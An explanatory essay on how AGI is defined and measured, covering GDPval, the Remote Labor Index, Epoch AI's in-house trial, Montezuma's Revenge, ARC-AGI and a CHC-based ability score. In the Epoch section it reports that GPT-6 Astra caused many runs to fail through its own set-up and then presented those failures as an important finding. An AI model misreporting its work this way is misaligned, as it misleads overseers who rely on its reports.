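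This doesn't mean that GPT-5.4 could do 83% of the work in those occupations. Each task comes with clear instructions and the necessary files, so the AI doesn't have to find out what needs doing, and it can't ask questions or respond to criticism. Work can also be preferred without being acceptable, since the better of two quotes may still contain a mistake that would lose the client.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) objects to choosing fields by their share of GDP, because AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields. Its alternative, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity and law, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. Leaving fields out makes sense for tracking the most advanced models, but it is a drawback for judging general ability, because a system could be weak in the omitted fields.

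### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on complete projects, using past work bought from experienced freelancers. The 240 projects include animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. Each consists of the brief, the input files and the work the professional delivered. The projects took people a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5. All but ten are private.

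A trained evaluator compares the AI's work with the professional's and decides whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is acceptable and at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists first, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

The best agent at launch, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. Scale AI, which developed the test with the Center for AI Safety, calculated that Manus would have earned $1,720, or 1.2% of the roughly $144,000 that all the projects were worth, so it had succeeded mostly on cheaper ones. Of the agents' failed submissions, 45.6% were below the standard a client would accept, and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, such as a video that stopped early or an empty folder.

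In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5 completed 38 projects (15.8%), compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project. The rise from six projects to 38 is far too large to be chance, but better models don't explain all of it, because the new agents also had stronger supporting software.

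The human standard is unusually high. The freelancers had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the platform Upwork and supplied work they had already finished. The human success rate is therefore automatically 100%, whereas real freelancers sometimes miss deadlines or disappoint clients. The evaluators also know which version is the AI's, which could make them judge it more harshly.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time. But only 2.5% of projects pass, and two evaluators who each passed that share at random would agree about 95% of the time. The high agreement is therefore little evidence that evaluators would agree about a borderline project.

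The projects are not a representative sample of remote work either. Mazeika and colleagues excluded back-end programming, which their platform couldn't easily evaluate and which AI may well be good at. They also excluded projects that required dealing with people, which AI may be less good at. These choices may bias the score in opposite directions, so it is hard to say whether 15.8% is too low or too high for remote work in general.

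### Epoch AI's trial on its own jobs

Epoch AI tested models on work its staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research. The first round had six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that graders used a list of requirements that a human employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In October the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

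Hong and colleagues still count 65% as a failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' output so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Someone who trusted that report would have been worse off than with no report, even though much of the work was sound.

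Hong (2026) published the next results in November in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. But two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

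The result "none on any task" is less absolute than it sounds, because Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task on the grounds that Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Staff now partly automate that work. If the organisers keep removing tasks that AI can do, the remaining ones will always make it look incapable. They should keep those tasks in the total so that the score can rise. The trial also uses the standard of a specialist research group, which most adults would fail to meet. It is therefore good evidence that AI can't yet replace Epoch's staff, but weak evidence against the claim that AI matches a typical person.

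### Why the scores are so far apart

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Epoch's trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | 240 freelance projects | Regular work at one research group |
| To succeed, the AI must | Equal or beat one expert in a blind comparison | Satisfy a client and match the professional | Meet every requirement for an employee |
| Score | 83.0% (GPT-5.4, March 2026) | 15.8% (Fable 5, July 2026) | No task passed; 82% of requirements met (Fable 5.2, November 2026) |

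GPT-5.5, which is newer than GPT-5.4 and comes from the same company, completed only 6.3% of the freelance projects, so differences between the models don't explain the gap.

Much of the gap comes from how the tests are scored. Suppose a project has 20 requirements and an AI meets each one 95% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it will average 95% on a checklist but deliver a flawless project only 36% of the time. It might still win most blind comparisons with a human expert, because the expert's work has flaws too. So the same AI could look nearly perfect, mediocre or better than a professional, depending on the scoring method.

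The work also differs. GDPval tasks largely involve producing documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which language models handle well. Many freelance projects require a video, a 3D model or a playable game, so the AI has to check how its work looks or sounds. Freelance projects also take longer on average, so an early mistake can spoil more of the later work.

An employer deciding whether to let AI work unsupervised should give the most weight to results from tests that require a finished, acceptable product. GDPval is more useful to a professional who plans to check and correct the AI's draft.

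### AGI in OpenAI's charter and contracts

OpenAI's charter sets its standard at "most economically valuable work", and a success rate of 15.8% on freelance projects is far from that. Even an AI that outperformed people in every job that can be done entirely from home might not meet the standard. In 2020 the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that these made up 37% of American jobs and paid 46% of all wages, which is less than "most" by either count. Such an AI could also do the desk work in other jobs, so it might pass if one counted tasks instead, but the charter doesn't specify which to count.

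Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI gave the vague idea of AGI financial consequences. Willison traces the agreement to 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The press later reported a test based on $100 billion in profits. That test was still indefinite because OpenAI's systems only had to be capable of generating the profits, so the companies could have ended up arguing about a projection before any money came in.

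Under their October 2025 agreement, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until an expert panel verified AGI. Microsoft would also keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had one to dispute it, so it was sensible to have an independent panel decide. In February 2026 the companies said that the contract's definition of AGI had not changed.

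The April 2026 terms cut the link between AGI and OpenAI's payments and capped the total that OpenAI will pay. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products now runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. In July, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported that Microsoft was giving up exclusive access in a further revision, though the April terms had already ended it. The charter's definition of AGI remains as a statement of OpenAI's mission.

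### Law, trust and the limits of a job title

Earning money or holding a job requires permission as well as ability. A hospital can't employ an unlicensed nurse, however skilled, and many clients would refuse to deal with a machine. A test that counted actual jobs would therefore partly measure laws and attitudes. Nilsson's version avoids this problem because it concerns what machines can do, whether or not anyone hires them. Blind grading also prevents prejudice against machines, but only for work that graders can judge without meeting the worker.

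Trust depends partly on ability, though, because people earn it by being reliable and admitting mistakes. A manager who stopped trusting GPT-6 Astra after it presented its own set-up error as a discovery would be responding to a real weakness.

Narrow machines can also take over a great deal of work. Around 1800, roughly three-quarters of American workers farmed. Tractors and combine harvesters, which are not intelligent, have since replaced most of that labour. If someone had written OpenAI's definition in 1800, a collection of farm machines might have come close to meeting it, except for the words "highly autonomous". To avoid counting such a collection as general intelligence, a test can require one system to do many jobs, including some that its developer didn't know about, as Nilsson and Ng would. The Metaculus unified-system clause serves the same purpose.

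The number of fully automated occupations is also a slow measure of progress. If AI can do 19 of the 20 tasks in every job, it can't fully take over any of them, so the count stays at zero until AI can do the last task in some job. Hong and colleagues suggest that something like this explains why AI has affected the economy less than its benchmark scores would predict. Employers also need time to reorganise after a system becomes able to do a job. The measure is hard to fake, so it is still useful for confirming that AI has reached human level, but it gives governments and workers very little warning.

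Counting the tasks an AI can do gives an earlier signal, but it exaggerates progress if the AI still can't do a task that the rest of the job depends on, such as noticing that a result makes no sense. Ng's format is a reasonable compromise because a few days of work can include the awkward parts of a job, and testers don't have to wait for an employer to hire the AI.

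## Tests of learning an unfamiliar task: Montezuma's Revenge and ARC-AGI

A candidate in Ng's test learns a job over several days, but a model trained on thousands of call-centre transcripts has less to learn than a person who has never worked in a call centre. If the two end up equally good at taking calls, the person has learned more. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) bases a definition of intelligence on this difference and introduces the first ARC puzzles to measure it. Montezuma's Revenge, the Atari game in the weak Metaculus question, tests something similar because the question limits how long a system may practise.

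### Skill, and how efficiently a system acquires it

Chollet complained that AI researchers measured skill at particular tasks, such as board games, and treated it as intelligence. Developers can raise a system's skill at a task as much as they like by building in knowledge of the task, as IBM's engineers did when they tuned Deep Blue for chess, or by supplying more training data. The system's score then rises even if it is no better at tasks that nobody prepared it for.

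He defined intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill across a range of tasks. Leaving out some weights, his formula averages this quantity over the tasks:

skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knew about the task at the start, and experience is the relevant information it took in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the share of a good solution that the training examples don't reveal. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on equally difficult tasks, but one needed a hundred times as much prior knowledge and practice. By this measure, that system is a hundredth as intelligent as the other, although an ordinary benchmark would give both the same score.

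Nobody can calculate the formula's exact value for a real system, because Chollet measures information by the length of the shortest program that could produce it, and no general method can find that length. A practical test has to approximate the formula by using tasks that need only knowledge everyone has and by allowing very little practice.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is a dialogue in which one speaker doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence can be reduced to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. That seems fair, since a surgeon who learns new techniques slowly after thirty years of practice is still a good surgeon. Someone who defines AGI by the work it can do has no reason to penalise a system for needing a lot of training, unless the work is likely to change.

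### Why Montezuma's Revenge was hard

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer through the rooms of an underground pyramid. In the first room, the explorer has to climb down a ladder, jump to a rope, get down to the floor, leap over a rolling skull and climb up to a key. The game gives no points until he touches the key, and most mistakes kill him.

This is a problem for reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns to repeat those that led to a reward. In an Atari game like Breakout, random movements sometimes hit the ball, so the system can start learning at once. In Montezuma's Revenge, random movements almost never reach the key. The joystick and button allow 18 combinations at each moment. If 20 choices in a row had to be right, a random player would succeed about once in 10²⁵ tries. The real game is easier than this, because many slightly different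 routes lead to the key. Even so, DeepMind's DQN, which learned dozens of other Atari games from the screen, scored zero on this one.

Later systems generated their own rewards for novelty. In OpenAI's random network distillation, from 2018, one neural network gives each screen a fixed, arbitrary code, and a second network learns to predict that code. The second network's error is larger for new screens than for familiar ones, so it can serve as a reward for reaching them.

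Anthony's criterion allows less than 100 hours of play. The game runs at 60 frames a second, so that is 21.6 million frames.

| System | Play used | Hours at normal speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, 2015 | 200 million frames | 930 | No points |
| DQN with a novelty reward, 2016 | 50 million frames | 230 | 15 rooms |
| Random network distillation, 2018 | 2 billion frames | 9,100 | Occasionally all 24 rooms |
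| Agent57, 2020 | Nearly 80 billion frames | 370,000 | Above a human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard Atari set |
| MEME, 2022 | 390 million frames | 1,800 | The same, with 200 times less play |

The limit on practice is therefore the hard part. Forecasters had expected competent play soon. On Anthony's *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge?* (2017), the last estimate before forecasting closed in August 2018 was June 2019. The weak question, written two years later, requires learning the game within the practice limit, which none of the systems in the table did, though a person might manage it in a few evenings.

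The wording leaves open whether the system must visit all 24 rooms in a single game or across all its games. "Explore" suggests the second reading, which is easier to satisfy.

### Was the game the only criterion left?

Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick remarked in early 2026 that Montezuma's Revenge was the only item on the weak question's list that AI had not yet done. According to the article, he was drawing on a post by Stefan Schubert that credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd problems and GPT-4 with the SAT.

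On the strict wording, Mollick was wrong. His list combines three systems, while the unified-system clause requires one. GPT-3 had also missed its threshold, and GPT-4.5 had won five-minute games against untrained judges. gentic.news' *The Threshold of Weak AGI* makes a separate mistake by equating a 75% score on the SAT with the 75th percentile. But Mollick was right that Montezuma's Revenge stood out, because it was the only criterion for which no general model had even a disputable result.

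That still seems true in early December 2026, since no developer appears to have published a run in which a general model explored all 24 rooms within the limit. whybyfire's *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blog post about trying OpenAI's screen-reading agent on games, suggests that GPT-3 and Agent57 "resolved in spirit" the question in 2020. This gets the spirit of the criterion backwards, because Agent57's skill came from extensive training. It needed the equivalent of about 42 years of continuous play and trained a separate copy of itself for each game.

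The missing result may reflect a lack of interest more than a lack of ability. Game-playing systems usually act on every fourth frame, so 100 hours of play involves 5.4 million decisions. If a language model made every decision itself, at one cent each, the attempt would cost $54,000, which is a lot to spend on settling a forecasting question about a 1984 game. It would be much cheaper to have the model write a program that plays the game. Given how well the leading models now learn unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, one of them would probably pass if somebody organised the attempt. The main doubt is timing, because the ARC-AGI-3 games wait for the player's next move, whereas in Montezuma's Revenge a jump a fraction of a second late is fatal.

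### Walkthroughs, home-made programs and game memory

A judge of such an attempt would have to settle some awkward cases.

Many maps and walkthroughs of the game are online, and any large language model was probably trained on some. Greg Kamradt, who leads the non-profit ARC Prize, said in a 2025 talk, according to AI Engineer's summary, that a familiar game can't cleanly separate learning during play from recalling earlier information. The Metaculus wording limits how many SAT papers a system may train on but doesn't restrict walkthroughs, so remembering one doesn't disqualify a system. Putting a walkthrough in the model's instructions should disqualify it, because the system must learn from "just visual inputs". To gauge how much the model learned by playing, a judge can ask it to describe the 24 rooms before it starts. A better check is to rearrange the rooms and move the keys, which makes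 the walkthrough useless but leaves the game equally hard for a newcomer.

A program that the model writes during the test can count as part of the system, under the conditions set out for the unified-system clause. A harder case is a model that writes its own simulation of the game and practises in it. If the model built the simulation from what it saw on the screen, the practice shouldn't count towards the 100 hours, because a person who plans the next jump while away from the game isn't playing either. But time spent in a downloaded copy counts in full, because the copy is the same game.

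Reading the game's memory breaks the rule. An Atari console has only 128 bytes of memory, which include the explorer's position and the room number, so a system that can read them doesn't have to interpret the picture. The "standard controls" also exclude saving the game at a good moment and returning to it after each failure. The original version of Go-Explore, a system from Uber's AI laboratory that far outscored its predecessors, relied on saving and returning in this way. Pausing while the model thinks seems acceptable, because the limit is on the equivalent amount of play.

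Pokémon shows how much these rulings matter. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* in May 2025 after about 800 hours, and took about 400 on a second run, while a person needs perhaps 30. Its harness read the game's memory and told it which squares it could walk on. Pokémon also waits for the player's input and has a great many published walkthroughs, so it should be easier for a language model than Montezuma's Revenge. Yet in March 2026, TBPN Digest (2026) still described exploration and strategy as a major bottleneck for AI, even in Pokémon. *hurtling through 2026* (2026) uses a fairer standard. Its author had given about an 80% chance that by the end of the year AI would match an average child of ten at Pokémon or a game of similar difficulty, provided that nobody had trained the model specially for the game or built its harness around it. Gemini's 2025 run would not have qualified.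 A judge could apply the same two conditions to Montezuma's Revenge.

### How an ARC puzzle works

ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, followed by one grid without a partner. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to the last grid. A person might solve an easy one like this:

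1. The first pair starts with green lines on a black background. In the second grid, some black cells between the lines have turned yellow.
2. The obvious guess is that any black cell between two green ones turns yellow.
3. In the next pair, one green outline has a gap, and the cells inside it stay black. The guess was wrong. Only areas that green completely encloses turn yellow.
4. The third pair is larger and more complicated, and the new rule fits it.
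5. The solver fills in the answer to the last grid cell by cell. One wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong, though the solver gets a second attempt.

The puzzles rely on ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting, symmetry and being inside something. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the solver sees only a few examples of it. Chollet tried to keep the denominator of his formula roughly equal for people and machines, so that differences in score would reflect differences in intelligence.

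A solver can produce a correct grid without grasping the rule, so *PotARCin* (2026) tests whether a model can apply the rule it inferred to closely related tasks.

One successful method is to turn the rule into a program. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which several agents each write and test programs that transform the grids, and another agent reviews and revises their answers. The system runs on a compressed open-source model without internet access, and scored 87.22% on the second version of ARC-AGI.

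### Three versions in seven years

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Task | Grid puzzles | Harder grid puzzles | Games without instructions |
| Human baseline | 64% for an average person in one study | 60% for an average person; at least two people solved each puzzle | Median number of actions among people who finished a level |
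| Early best score | 20% (2020) | Single digits | 0.51% |
| Best score by December 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100%, or 81.2% with the standard harness |

Progress on the first version of ARC-AGI was slow. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the best scores reached only about 34% by early 2024, although language models had grown more than 10,000-fold since 2020. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing power.

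ARC Prize, which Chollet founded with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, released the second version three months later. Aguilera Briones describes it as a response to systems that had beaten the first by using more computing power. It seemed to work at first, when eWeek reported that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.3% and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 scored zero. But by July 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-5.6 at 92.5%.

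Reported human scores on ARC vary widely. People consistently score above 95%, Chollet has said, according to The Decoder, but psychologists at New York University found an average of 64% on the first version's public evaluation puzzles. On the second version, ARC Prize gives a human panel a score of 100% because it counts a puzzle as solved if any two people solved it. The average participant scored 60%, and some may not have tried very hard. Leading models now score far above the average person on both versions, even though the puzzles are supposed to be easy for people.

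Cost varies even more than accuracy. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), whereas the expensive o3 run had cost thousands of dollars per puzzle by early estimates. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found systems with similar accuracy that differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that learned from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It had no stored knowledge of the world, which makes its 44% more impressive by Chollet's definition than the same score from a large language model, but it reached only 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

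In the competition that ended in December 2026, entrants again had to run their systems offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, up from 24.03% a year before. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) calls the award the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Four teams passed 85%, so doing well on these puzzles no longer takes a giant company's budget.

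### Games without instructions

The third version of ARC-AGI replaces puzzles with small games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that an agent receives a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a set of legal actions. Nobody tells it which cells are objects, what the actions do or how to win. It has to experiment, form a theory of the game and use that theory to plan.

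The score depends on how many actions the agent needs on each level compared with people seeing the game for the first time. An agent that finishes every level but wastes many actions gets a low score. This brings the test much closer to Chollet's definition, because the number of actions measures how much experience of the game the agent needed.

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for puzzle-solving ability. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. About half of the people who finished a level therefore took more actions than the baseline, and a typical person would score below 100%.

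In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored under 1%, as The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on 2 September. The test had lasted just over five months, not the year or so that Chollet had predicted in February.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Astra invented a shorthand for tracking each game, with entries recording which button moved which object. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrol movements in a maze game.

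Astra's 99.9% came from OpenAI's own harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard harness, which preserves only the notes that the model chooses to keep. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) points out that Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's harness even with its reasoning effort set to none. Constantin also objects to the popular comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because Sol used the standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

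OpenAI's harness contains no knowledge of the games, so the score achieved with it is legitimate evidence that the complete system can learn them. Every human player also has memory between moves. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led with the standard harness in December, at 81.2%, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with that harness and 100% with OpenAI's.

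Better software had already raised the scores of older models. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. They report that this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13% to 95%. They reran any game that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, which inflates the final score but could explain only a little of the 82-point rise. The older models' low scores were apparently due in large part to poor note-keeping rather than an inability to learn.

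ARC Prize paid $18,817 for Astra's 99.9% run. It paid human participants about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. With the standard harness, runs with less reasoning often cost more. The run at maximum effort cost $26,098, while the run with no reasoning cost $49,791 and scored 35.2%.

### Moving the goalposts, or fixing the measure

A poster in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions* predicted that language models would score highly on the third version of ARC-AGI and that believers would take this as proof that AGI was imminent. The poster expected Chollet to then say that companies had gamed the test, and to release a fourth version.

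Much of this happened. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, and the consultancy Forrester published *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. However, Forrester's first stage of AGI works "within a specific domain under close supervision", which most people would call narrow AI. ARC Prize is preparing a fourth version for early 2027. But it called Astra's results on the third a milestone worth celebrating and didn't accuse OpenAI of gaming the test. It added that it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

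ARC Prize replaced the first two versions because it had grounds to think that high scores on them no longer measured what it wanted. Developers had beaten the first partly by spending heavily on computing. To prepare for the second, they tried to guess every possible kind of task in advance, which Chollet described to Fast Company as "preemptive brute forcing". ARC Prize is replacing the third version for a different reason. It accepts that Astra learned the games, but says that they are small, predictable worlds with fixed goals, unlike real life. The replacement extends the test to new abilities without invalidating the earlier result.

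Aguilera Briones objects that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. The latest results give this some support. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the second version in November 2026 and 2.55% on the third. A good score on grid puzzles evidently doesn't guarantee much ability to learn a game, at least without better supporting software.

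Critics are also right that Chollet has lowered his claims for the original test. In 2019 he wrote that it enabled "fair general intelligence comparisons between AI systems and humans". By January 2025, after o3 had done well on it, he was calling it the most basic test of fluid intelligence possible. He said that passing it showed a system had some ability to deal with new problems, but indicated very little about how close the system was to a person. ARC Prize was more careful with the third version. It said at the launch, before Astra's result, that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

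Chollet will consider AGI to have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This fits ARC Prize's definition of AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra has met the efficiency requirement for one family of games, but not yet for every skill a human can acquire.

Nobody can say when this condition has been met, because the search for a remaining gap could always go on for another year. A forecasting site therefore could not use it. Limiting the search would make the condition checkable. For example, organisers could give several independent teams six months and a fixed budget to find a task that nine out of ten adults can learn in an hour and the system can't. If every team failed, that would be strong evidence that no gap remains.

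The fourth version may not serve this purpose. Faisal reports that it will focus on an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas. For the earlier tests, ARC Prize (2025) chose tasks that were relatively easy for people, so a machine that failed them lacked something ordinary people have. If most adults can't do the new tasks, a machine could fail them and still have human-level general intelligence.

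## Scoring a system against the range of human abilities

A system could finish every ARC-AGI-3 game and still be unable to recognise a tune, follow a film or remember last week's conversation. Some researchers therefore test many abilities separately and compare each with human performance. The results show the system's strengths and weaknesses, and can also be combined into one score.

The best-known scheme of this kind comes from *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025). They define an AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. Dan Hendrycks also led the work on the MMLU exam. His 32 co-authors include Gary Marcus and the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who helped develop the theory behind the scheme.

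### The theory behind the scores

Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory classifies human mental abilities. Psychologists developed it by giving people many tests and using factor analysis to find which scores rise and fall together. For example, people who know a lot of history also tend to have large vocabularies, so the theory treats both as signs of a broader ability, acquired knowledge.

The theory has three layers, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). The lowest contains more than 80 narrow abilities, such as memory span. The middle layer contains the broad abilities, 16 in one list, and the top layer is general intelligence. Publishers have revised almost all the major individual intelligence tests along these lines since the late 1990s. AI researchers, however, have mostly debated general intelligence without drawing on this work, according to *The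 Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

Psychologists settled the theory's list of abilities before anyone was arguing about AGI, so a developer can't quietly drop an ability on which its system does badly. But Aguilera Briones points out that Hendrycks and colleagues still had to adapt the tests and choose the weights, and the theory's authority doesn't extend to those choices.

### From test items to a percentage

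Hendrycks and colleagues assign ten points to each of ten abilities and equate a score of 100% with AGI. They specify tasks rather than a finished exam, and anyone can grade a system by hand using the best tests available, so two careful graders could reach different totals.

Most points depend on a cut-off. A system earns both points for science if it gets the top mark in two of three subjects (physics, chemistry and biology) in the American Advanced Placement exams, which school students take for university credit. It earns four points for avoiding hallucinations, or invented facts, if its hallucination rate is below 5% when it answers short factual questions without searching the internet, and no points otherwise.

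Inductive reasoning is scored on a finer scale. The system attempts Raven's matrices, puzzles in which one piece of a pattern is missing, once from pictures and once from written descriptions. On each version, it earns no points for a result below the human median, one point for a result from the median up to the 90th percentile, and two points for a result at or above the 90th percentile.

These standards are higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. By definition, nine out of ten people fall short of the 90th percentile, and full marks in mathematics require competition algebra and multivariable calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100% describes someone highly proficient in everything they test. Burnell and colleagues criticize existing schemes for lacking robust comparisons with people. Without such comparisons, it is hard to say what a typical graduate would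 score.

| Ability (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a competition algebra problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Complete a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film just shown | 2 | 4 |
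| Long-term memory storage | Recall a short story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in one minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Match a cube to its unfolded pattern | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Pick the larger of two numbers quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 a total of 58%, and some later work still uses that figure.

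The zeros for memory storage come from tests that span two sessions. A tester might give the system a new 3,000-word story, end the session, and ask about the plot after the equivalent of 48 hours of other activity. Other tests check whether the system still follows a user's preferences a week later. GPT-4 and GPT-5 failed because they stored no new information after training. They could use anything in the current conversation, but couldn't use it in a later conversation unless other software supplied it again.

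Some of the memory items are harsh. One requires the system to recall at least 90% of a list of 10 to 20 words after 48 hours, which few people could do after hearing the list once. Failing to remember the plot of a story is a much clearer sign that a system's memory falls short of a human's.

No total for a 2026 model appears to be public. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models would probably gain some points. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, which means working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback and noticing when the rule changes. Hendrycks and colleagues relate this test to ARC-AGI-3, on which the leading models now score highly. But adaptation is worth only one point and memory storage is worth ten, so a judge can't estimate a current model's total without running the memory tests.

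Adam Khoja, a co-author of the paper, and Hiscott argue in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025) that AI is about halfway to AGI and that ordinary research and engineering will cover most of the remaining distance. Khoja estimates a 50% chance that an AI system will score at least 95% by the end of 2028. Calling this halfway assumes that the remaining points are about as hard to earn as the first 57. GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4, but none of those points were for storing memories, which is the hardest part, so the past rate of progress is a poor guide to future progress there.

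### What an average can hide

Suppose a system scores 100% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth. Its simple average is 90%, but its geometric mean is 0%, because the geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. The table shows how both averages change as the weakest score improves and the other nine stay at 100%.

| Weakest score | Simple average | Geometric mean |
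|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 63% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% |

Fourati (2025) argues in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that scores should penalise uneven profiles. A simple average lets strength in one ability offset weakness in another, but abilities depend on each other. Reasoning requires working memory and learning requires lasting memory, so a system without lasting memory can't compensate by being better at algebra.

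His formula covers a range of averages. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, it is

((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the simple average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and lower values of p penalise weak scores even more. Fourati's combined measure averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. Using the earlier figures, he gives GPT-5 58% by simple average, 16% by geometric mean and 24% by the combined measure. GPT-4 gets 27%, 0% and 7% on the same three measures.

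GPT-5's true geometric mean is zero because its memory score is zero. Fourati gets 16% by replacing zeros with a millionth of full marks so that the result isn't zero. With the same substitution, the system with nine perfect scores would get 25%. If he had used a hundredth instead, that system would get 63% and GPT-5 would get 39%. The argument against simple averages is sound, but these percentages depend heavily on an arbitrary choice of replacement value.

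Fourati also points out that GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because percentages on unrelated scales can be close by chance. The best models have since passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2, but that doesn't show that they can remember a story for two days.

He goes too far when he also applies the geometric mean within each ability. GPT-5's reasoning score drops from 70% to 19%, mainly because it failed the card-sorting test for adaptation. That test has a single cut-off, so a near miss and a complete failure both count as zero. Because the geometric mean is so sensitive to zeros, it should be used with tests that distinguish near misses from complete failures.

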